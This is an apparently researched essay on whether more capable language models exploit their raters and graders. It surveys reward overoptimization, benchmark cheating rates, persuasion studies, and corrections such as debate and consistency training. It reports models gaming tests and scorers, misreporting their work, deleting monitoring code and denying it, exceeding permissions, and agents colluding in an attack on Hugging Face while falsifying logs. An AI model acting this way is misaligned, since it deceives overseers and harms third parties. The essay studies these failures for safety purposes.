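Many experiments on whether misconduct spreads used small or older models, while Cotra's prediction concerns stronger ones. She expects a model that understands its judges better to exploit them in worse ways, which could mean four things. The model might exploit its judges more often. It might get better at persuading them, so that they catch fewer of its false claims. Its exploits might do harm further from the task. Or it might start to exploit its judges on purpose, for its own ends.

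These changes need not happen together. Suppose an older model makes false claims on 40 tasks and its judges believe 30% of them, while a newer model makes false claims on 20 tasks and its judges believe 70%. The newer model makes fewer false claims, but its judges end up with 14 false beliefs instead of 12. If the newer model also has access to a company's live systems, each of those beliefs could do more harm.

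### True reward against measured reward

The earliest careful measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how far a policy can optimise a reward model before the true quality of its answers falls. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the raters and treated its score, the "gold reward", as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then trained GPT-3 models to score well on the smaller reward models.

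The gold reward first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as. α sets how fast true reward improves at first, and β sets how strongly further drift reduces it. The formula implies that true reward peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

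Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5, and the measured reward rises by 1 for each unit of drift. Gao and colleagues found that measured reward grew roughly linearly.

| Drift (d) | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.00 |
| 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.51 |

A developer who saw only the middle column would think training was going well throughout. A similar formula describes the results when developers generate many answers and keep the one that scores best. The researchers chose that formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

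They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They expected the larger one to exploit the reward model faster, but its true reward peaked after almost the same amount of drift, and the gap between its measured and true reward was almost the same. Larger reward models and more comparisons clearly reduced the damage, so at this scale, strengthening the reward model changed the outcome more than strengthening the policy did.

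That is a small piece of evidence against the idea that exploitation automatically gets worse as models become more capable. It comes from only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may no longer hold once models are capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model, which theirs were not.

We also learn little about human raters from the experiment, because the gold reward was correct by definition. Real raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and Gao and colleagues say their set-up leaves this out. They measured how a policy exploits the errors that a reward model adds to its raters' judgments. Their formula also implies that repeated rounds of fresh comparisons raise true reward. This follows if the labels are accurate, but raters who share a blind spot would make the same mistakes in every round.

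Two later papers extend this research, but neither deals with a policy that changes what its raters believe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. In its experiments, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far developers should let a policy drift, given the number of comparisons used to train its reward model.

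### One researcher's hard tasks

Greenblatt's observations of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, published in April 2026, bear more directly on the question about people, because he was often the person the models misled. His Redwood Research essay describes cheating as well as unfinished work. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

In one project, he had several copies of a model try to raise a score in parallel, and one copy got a much better result by blatantly cheating. He asked another model to merge the approaches and explain how they differed. It didn't clearly point out the cheating, so he wasted time tuning a mixture that included it. When he asked about that approach, the model immediately said that it cheated. Another time, a model wrote a set of test questions that gave away part of the reasoning they were meant to test. It showed him a neatly formatted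 sample without comment, then named the flaw as soon as he asked about problems.

The models usually admitted problems when Greenblatt asked, and he had not seen an Anthropic model tell a direct, obviously intentional lie. But when he required models to state that they had completed a list of steps before they could stop, they sometimes said so falsely. When a reviewing model said that something was missing, they often invented an excuse, such as a time limit that didn't exist. They were much more likely to act if Greenblatt even hinted at the same thing.

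His general impression is that models are improving faster at making work seem good than at doing good work. If so, people are detecting a smaller share of the flaws. But this is one expert's impression, and he uses models in an unusual way, on long, unsupervised tasks. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary software to see far fewer problems. He also found more cheating in Opus 4.6 than in 4.5, but he started giving models tasks that invite cheating at about the time he switched, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is worse.

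Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these faults would be greatly reduced by April 2027 and a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone by then. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. At the start of 2025 he expected the main danger to be increasingly sophisticated and blatant hacking, but by April 2026 he thought it was more likely to be sloppy work that looks good.

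### The developers' assessments

Developers describe their models more favourably. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on nearly everything it could measure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September 2026, calls GPT-6 Astra the "most intelligent and aligned model in the world".

Greenblatt replies to Anthropic that models misbehave most near the limit of their ability, and that this limit rises as models improve. If testers use the same tasks every year, the tasks get easier for each new model and its behaviour seems to improve. Impossible tasks avoid this problem because they are impossible for every model. On such tasks, he notes, Mythos Preview hacked the grading about 20% of the time even when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models.

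Outsiders can only partly check these assessments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they kept all their conclusions.

### A measurement that cheating spoiled

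METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats.

That choice rarely mattered much, but it determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model obtained the expected answer from material it was not supposed to see.

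| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if testers count cheating as failure, 50% if they discard the four runs, and 70% if they count cheating as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks would be longer than the model's horizon in the first case, equal to it in the second and shorter in the third.

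METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledged cheating and fabrication in its documentation.

The cheats exploited automatically scored tasks, so they are not direct evidence about paid raters. But they show that a capable model can spoil a measurement of its own capability, and that people have to examine more than the score to notice.

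METR was somewhat reassured by how open the misconduct was. If OpenAI's monitoring could catch the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It had reason to take this possibility seriously, because the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR saw the model reason about how it was being evaluated.

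This argument makes it hard to say which test results would be reassuring, because rare cheating might be a sign of a worse problem than frequent cheating. The argument is still reasonable if testers have another way to tell an honest model from one that is careful not to get caught. METR says this would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### Cheating rates across developers

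Two sets of results published since then show that cheating does not simply rise with capability. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, a test built by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan later measured how often models exploited the scoring in 25 scenarios.

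| Developer | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Meta | 39% (Muse Spark 1.3) | – |
| DeepSeek | 75% | – |
| Google | 75% (Gemini) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 78% (Grok) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in Gray Swan's results, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports. Both companies make some of the most capable models available, so a lack of ability to cheat doesn't explain the difference between a rate of 1% and one of 60%. The obvious explanation is differences in training. This supports 1a3orn's suspicion that persistent hacking is largely a data problem that developers can fix.

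Low cheating rates are harder to interpret if a model can recognise tests. A model that cheated 20% of the time when it thought it wasn't being tested, but recognised 95% of tests and behaved well in them, would have a measured rate of 1%. There is no direct evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra hides cheating in this way. But OpenAI reported that it showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models may learn in training that the most efficient way to get reward is to evade whoever is monitoring them.

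Both tests mostly concern shortcuts in assigned tasks. A model could stop taking those shortcuts and still mislead a person about how the work went.

### Worse reports from a better worker

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and exceeded its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in how it "communicates back to the user" about its work.

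Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was better at finishing hard tasks, with less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the work is complete. In April, Greenblatt had expected roughly this pattern, with faster progress on quitting early than on overselling, though he was mainly describing another company's models.

This is the clearest case of a more capable model giving people less reliable accounts of its work, but it does not show that raters' mistakes were the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI had not yet found the cause when it decided to cancel the release, and that it planned to investigate. Raters may have approved of reports that left out problems, but automated graders that reward a finished task and ignore the report could have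 had the same effect.

The decision also supports part of the optimists' case, since OpenAI found the problem in testing before the public had the model, but the next release weakens that support. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, describes "Blocker Deception", in which a model leaves out obstacles it knows about when it reports on its work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, even though both were more likely to do this than GPT-6 Astra and did only about as well on most alignment tests. The commentator thezvi argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the problem gets harder and the tests less trustworthy as models improve.

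A comparison with Gray Swan's results shows that the model with the lowest rate of exploiting automatic scoring was also among those that had become worse at telling people what had gone wrong. Developers may be reducing exploitation faster than they are improving reporting, because software can check whether a model took a forbidden shortcut in a test scenario, but it is much harder to check whether a report left out something its reader would have wanted to know.

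Some models may also have become less ready to admit misconduct. Ekonomist's *OpenAI testlerinde şok davranış*, a Turkish news report, describes an internal OpenAI test in which GPT-6 Astra deleted code that monitored it, then denied doing so when engineers asked. OpenAI said the model had no malicious intent and had treated the monitoring as an obstacle to finishing its task. The models in Greenblatt's projects usually told the truth when he asked directly. One false denial doesn't establish a trend, and a model can give a wrong answer because it has lost track of a long piece of work. But if false denials became common, asking a model would no longer be an easy way to check its conduct.

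### Out-persuading people

The strongest evidence on skill comes from studies that ask models to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, but that this has changed. In three of the paper's experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

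| Persuader | Rise in agreement over the comparison group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people hired online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the policies and had about eight paid hours to research them. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

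The advantage came largely from volume. The models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

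People could hardly tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (correlation of 0.05).

Longer answers would make it much harder for raters to catch false claims. Suppose an answer contains one important false claim, and a rater has time to check four claims chosen at random. The rater would find the false claim a third of the time if the answer contained 12 claims, but only about 11% of the time if it contained 37. In the earlier 100-task example, false claims increased the model's expected reward whenever raters caught fewer than 70% of them. A model could therefore get more reward from lying just by writing more, without understanding anything about the rater.

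But Hackenburg and colleagues studied people forming opinions about policy. A paid rater with guidelines, a known task and a reason to look for mistakes should catch more errors, as should someone who can run a program to see whether it works. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, so the results don't show what training on ratings teaches models to do without being asked. Accuracy also varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

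Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is reassuring for elections but less so for training, because a rater usually gives a verdict within minutes and the model learns from it at once.

### How far the harm reaches

The reach of models' misconduct has grown most visibly. A model that answers questions can mislead the person who asked, but an agent with tools can harm people who have nothing to do with the task. This happened in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Engadget, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents also broke into a German coding forum, a service that distributes Ruby software, and Australia's Medicare system. In more than 50 cases, they uploaded ChatGPT users'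 images to photo-sharing sites.

These incidents required skill, but they also required access that developers had given the agents or failed to block. They don't show that the agents cheated more often than earlier models. An older model with the same tendency to cheat and no way to reach another company's systems would have caused only a bad test result.

The Hugging Face attack also began with automated grading. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Two of them work for METR, and Greenblatt took part as a contractor. They examined around 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. According to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026), one agent concluded that its task could not be solved legitimately. It opened a channel through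 which about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, helped each other cheat, and this led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack supports a more general form of Cotra's argument, in which a capable model that cannot earn its score honestly looks for whatever determines the score. It is not evidence that fooling raters leads to hacking companies, because nobody rated these agents' answers by hand.

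### What the agents were after

The investigators looked in the agents' written reasoning for why they joined the attack. The most common reason was to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. Other reasons were to get solutions to particular tasks or access to shared equipment. The agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although one of the worst cases involved malicious code submitted with a misleading description.

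The agents worked for days, tried one approach after another and reasoned explicitly about their judge, which is far more than a reflex. This looks a good deal like playing the training game, with software as the judge. But the investigators' summary describes no plan to gain power for its own sake, and nearly everything the agents did was aimed at doing well on the test they were taking.

Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others. In Mallen's terms, a model that wanted only the reward on its current episode would have had no reason to do that. The agents may have cared about the group's success or gone along with a role that other agents offered them, as language models often do. Either way, a weak motive in each agent was enough to produce a coordinated attack.

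The evidence about motives has limits. Written reasoning may not reflect what caused an action. The main model was an internal one the investigators call "highly-persistent", and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, so the findings may not apply to the models people normally use. Nearly all the data covered a single week, and OpenAI supplied it.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning.

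Many of the agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer because they wrongly thought it would fail any agent that had obviously cheated. They worked hard to make the cheating look legitimate, including by trying to alter the record of what they had done. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent deliberately falsified the output of a command, though the cases the investigators saw were crude tests that anyone could spot.

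## Whether better raters and corrections remove deception or hide it

The falsified command outputs in the Hugging Face transcripts were crude, and developers can train a model not to produce anything like them. Those who expect cosmetic misalignment think developers will keep finding faults and training them away, much as OpenAI noticed that a GPT-4o update was sycophantic and withdrew it within days. Others think such training removes the errors people can find but makes the model more likely to produce ones they can't.

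Cotra points out in *Without specific countermeasures* that both sides could expect researchers to train out the misbehaviour they find in early models and eventually stop finding any. This would happen if training made models honest, but also if models learned to anticipate the tests. Counting discovered faults therefore can't settle the disagreement. Researchers need another way to learn the truth, such as a hidden answer key or a later outcome.

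### What each correction rewards

Cotra expects six simple measures to work well for everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or a model suddenly deleting a customer's code. But she argues that each one changes which behaviour earns the most reward without making honesty the best strategy.

Developers could hire better raters and have well-informed people judge how a model treats less-informed ones. For example, the model might answer questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, while people who know it isn't score the model's honesty. The Cold Takes appendices describe extending this into a series, with older schoolchildren judging how a model treats younger ones, in the hope that the model learns to be honest with everyone. Cotra replies that a model that understood its training would know where the series ended. It could act as though the best available raters were always judging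 it, and still mislead them about whatever they get wrong.

Changing the instructions has a similar limit. Asking a language model to answer as a wise adviser can make it more accurate. But if ordinary people still rate the answers, the model gets the highest ratings by answering the way they imagine a wise adviser would.

Requiring explanations works best where people can easily check a proof or demonstration, as in mathematics and physics. In economics or policy, the evidence can usually be interpreted in more than one way. Raters can also be wrong about what counts as a good argument. For example, the Church scholars in Cotra's medieval example would have wanted support from scripture.

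More diverse training could make raters' errors partly cancel out. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a gem that was always yellow, and it learned to seek yellow objects. With gems of many colours, it would probably have learned to seek gems. Cotra accepts that a model may manipulate people less if it cannot tell who is judging it, but she expects a capable model to pick up clues about its rater. Some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone anyway.

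In adversarial tests, developers give a model an apparent chance to misbehave, for instance by editing its own scores, and penalise it if it does. Real opportunities then become riskier for the model, because they might be tests. But a model doing original research might find a security hole that it was confident no human understood, and conclude that no human could have planted it as a test.

When developers discover bad behaviour, they can also go back and replace the original reward with a large negative one. Cotra thinks this would mostly teach a model to avoid anything people might later uncover. If a model tried to seize control and failed, the penalty could make it more patient. Researchers have seen a mild form of this. When they penalised models for writing about cheating in their reasoning, some models stopped writing about it but went on cheating.

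Her replies concern a model that can work out what its raters will miss. If a model only has the habit of claiming success after long logs, penalising those claims may remove the habit.

### When a better rater makes honesty pay

In the 100-task example, honesty pays once raters catch more than 70% of false claims. This threshold applies separately to each group of tasks that the model can tell apart. Suppose the original raters catch half of the false claims on all 40 failed tasks. Better raters catch 90% on 30 of those tasks, half on another 8, and none on the last 2, which nobody knows how to check. A model that can tell the groups apart, and lies whenever lying pays, would behave like this:

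| Feedback | False claims made | Caught | Believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original raters | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Better raters | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Better raters, and a caught lie scores −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Correction helps a lot here, cutting the number of false claims that people believe from 20 to 2. But the developers now catch no lies, so they can't tell this model from one that never lies. Whether the last two lies matter depends on the tasks. They could be in obscure footnotes or in the company's reasons for believing its next model is safe.

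Harsher penalties wouldn't help with those two tasks, because a lie that nobody can catch always earns 1 point. If a caught lie scored −6, the threshold would fall to 10%, but the model would then score higher on average by denying a real success whenever raters were more than 10% likely to mistake its claim for a lie.

Making a model unsure which tasks people can check can deter lies that penalties alone can't. Suppose the developers add two failed tasks that look uncheckable but have answers the developers secretly know. If the model can't tell them from the two that really are uncheckable, it can expect people to catch half of its lies on the four tasks. When a caught lie scores −1, honesty has the higher expected score if the chance of being caught is above 35%, so the model does better by being honest on all four. This is the best case for adversarial tests, and it fails if the model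 can recognise the planted tasks.

### Feedback after the consequences

Evaluators can also catch more false claims by waiting to see how the advice turns out. A shopper who buys a television on a chatbot's advice soon finds out whether it has the promised resolution. *RLHS* tests a faster version, in which a language model simulates what happens after the advice and evaluators give feedback only after seeing the simulated outcome. Developers can keep the chatbot's conversation out of the simulation, so that the chatbot gains nothing by overstating how well things will turn out.

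The researchers trained small Llama models as shopping chatbots. Each simulated customer wanted a particular feature and could buy one of three products or none. The chatbot could see the products' features, but the customer had to ask. When customers rated the chatbot immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their choices fell below zero. In one case the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. When customers rated the chatbot after simulated outcomes instead, satisfaction and true value both rose.

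The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots trained in each of the two ways:

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| True value of the choice (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

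People rated the two chatbots almost equally right after the conversation, and could tell them apart only after learning what they had bought. This is good evidence that better feedback can remove deception instead of just hiding it, because the researchers knew which products met each person's requirements and could check the chatbots' advice.

People who didn't buy anything learned nothing further, so they still would not have known if a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot adopted this kind of tactic after the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of its training data.

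The chatbots trained on simulated outcomes also did better on tests unrelated to shopping. On a general test of trustworthiness, the average score for avoiding made-up claims rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the model trained on immediate feedback. The improvement in sycophancy was much smaller.

But hindsight helps only if the outcome occurs in time or a simulator can predict it well enough. *RLHS* acknowledges that its simple simulations may not capture long chains of cause and effect. A shopper can return a television, but a company that accepts a wrong argument about how a future AI system will behave may not discover the mistake in time to correct it.

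### Giving raters a critic

Raters can also get help before they decide. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Proponents hope a capable opponent will expose falsehoods the judge would otherwise miss. In 2022, Cotra knew of only one systematic study of debate, which used people as debaters and concluded that dishonest debaters often had a winning strategy.

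More recent results are better, though modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each claim in short turns. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard from a single adviser assigned to argue for one answer.

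Judges did clearly better with debate than with a lone adviser, but only a little better than the 50% they would get by guessing between two answers. In a separate experiment, weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Developers often use weaker AI models as judges, and debate helped these judges less reliably. With debate, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance.

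A judge's existing beliefs also affect how much debate helps. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate improved people's accuracy on disputed COVID-19 claims by 10% overall compared with a single adviser. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics, who had more mistakes to correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that judges were hard to help when they could see the output of an AI system they knew was usually right.

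*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a simpler aid, a single critic. A strong model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, compared with letting the first model defend its answer alone. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct answers about as often as before.

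In the two other pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also checked the solution much less often after a critique, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence in itself. A single critique worked about as well as a full exchange with rebuttals, so using critics could take fairly little compute.

An improvement of this size might not change which behavior training rewards. In the 100-task example, if a caught lie scores 0, catching ten percentage points more of the false claims would make honesty score higher than lying only if raters already caught between 60% and 70% of them.

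Neither Carro and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts, which could have taught them a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite two recent experiments that trained models through debate. One made a model better at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge. The other led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI model's feedback.

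### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training removes much of the need for raters. Developers train a model on its own outputs to give similar answers when they rephrase a question or ask it again. This should remove some errors, but the model can still give the same wrong answer each time.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the misbehaviour again. Two of these methods train a model to treat a leading question like a neutral one, one by matching its written answers across the two and the other by matching its internal activity.

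| Behaviour | Runs in which it decreased | Average change, matching answers (points) | Average change, matching internal activity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on a misleading cue | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The researchers suggest that sycophancy increased because it was the most stable behaviour. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacks varied a lot. Suppose a model flatters the user in 80% of its answers. If developers sample three answers and train on whichever behaviour the majority show, about 90% of the training examples will be flattering. If the model cheats in only 30% of its answers, about 22% of the training examples will show cheating.

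Retraining models on one of their own answers, without comparing several, also reduced reward hacking but left sycophancy almost unchanged. So the increase in sycophancy seems to come from selecting or revising answers, while much of the drop in reward hacking comes from retraining itself.

A correction can therefore remove erratic faults and strengthen a stable one without any deliberate concealment. This could mislead developers, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time offers them fewer clues that something is wrong.

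The result applies mainly to models that already have the fault. Consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training, but had almost no effect on the instruction-trained versions. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, but they expect it to be a coherent behaviour, which consistency training would be unlikely to remove.

### Reviewer models on real work

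On his own projects, Greenblatt has combined several corrections, telling models not to stop early, giving them checklists, splitting projects into smaller tasks and having other models review the work. In the Redwood Research essay, he estimates that measures he designed for a specific problem resolved about 80% of one part of it and about 50% of a related part. These are rough impressions, and he thinks a general-purpose system without his judgment would have done worse.

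When a working model started its own reviewer, it sometimes gave the reviewer instructions that led to a gentler review. Reviewers were more likely to find cheating when Greenblatt told them what kind to look for, but he had to know already what might be wrong. Occasionally, a persuasive write-up convinced a reviewer even when Greenblatt had described the exact form of cheating to it. Another correction, a very thorough checklist, made Opus 4.6 spend so long on unproductive steps that he thinks it did worse overall.

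Greenblatt also noticed that when the system managing a project used regular reviews to decide what to do next, a separate reviewer later judged the project's quality somewhat less accurately. He suspects that work optimised to satisfy one reviewer also tends to satisfy others, even when their procedures differ somewhat.

This supports the concern that correction can hide errors, though it is one person's observation. Greenblatt was using the models, not training them on the reviewers' verdicts. Training could strengthen the effect, since it would reward whatever got past the reviewers across many projects.

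### What commercial pressure would fix

Greenblatt expects companies to fix the easily noticed faults first, partly because they want models that can reliably help with their own research. In an appendix to the Redwood Research essay, he considers several ways they might do it:

- They could improve grading on commercially valuable tasks that are fairly easy to check. This might do little for safety research, except where it resembles ordinary engineering.
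- They could make models so good at raising easily measured scores that sloppiness elsewhere no longer holds back AI development. The harder-to-check work would stay as bad as before.
- They could use AI assistance to judge work on which human experts mostly agree. This would help with some safety research, but not with the most confusing questions.
- They could find training methods that make good behaviour carry over broadly. This might mostly solve the problem, unless the models were scheming.

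Commercial pressure may favour the first three, but Greenblatt doubts it will push companies hard to make models reliable on questions such as how to align a system far more capable than people.

Customers pay for some work that is hard to check, such as legal and strategic advice, so companies have some incentive to improve it. But customers often judge advice partly by how convincing it sounds, so even a company that responds to every complaint could end up with a model that is excellent at avoiding complaints but not necessarily at giving good advice.

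Companies also choose training methods based on how the resulting models behave in use. Greenblatt notes that this can favour a model that exploits its graders during training but behaves well afterwards. Such a model might just use a harmless trick only in training, or it might be a schemer.

He thinks commercial pressure might help a lot, and favours encouraging companies to spend more effort on reducing sloppiness instead of making models more capable. He recommends that safety researchers concentrate on work that is very hard to check, since companies will probably fix much of the rest themselves.

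### From checkable to uncheckable work

Nobody has yet shown that honesty learned on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that people cannot check. The most encouraging result is that the shopping chatbots' improvement extended beyond shopping, but the researchers measured it on standard tests with known answers.

The experiments with critics leave the question open. Elasky and colleagues describe transfer to work that is harder to check as a hypothesis that needs further research. Carro and colleagues asked some judges about a different claim on the same topic as the debate they had read. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as the benefit transferring, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

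OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rarely exploited scoring but reported obstacles less reliably than GPT-6 Astra, so good behavior on scoring may not automatically transfer to honest reporting.

Researchers can test whether honesty spreads beyond the work that ordinary raters can check by including tasks that only experts can check. They would improve the feedback on the easy tasks, leave the feedback on the expert tasks unchanged, and then have experts mark the model's reports. Fewer false claims on both kinds of task would mean that honesty had spread, while fewer on the easy tasks alone would mean that the model had learned to avoid false claims only where raters could catch them.

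Such an experiment could still miss deception, because a capable model might recognise which questions experts can answer and be honest only on those. In the 100-task example, experts could mark the eight tasks on which raters catch half of the false claims, but not the two that nobody knows how to check.
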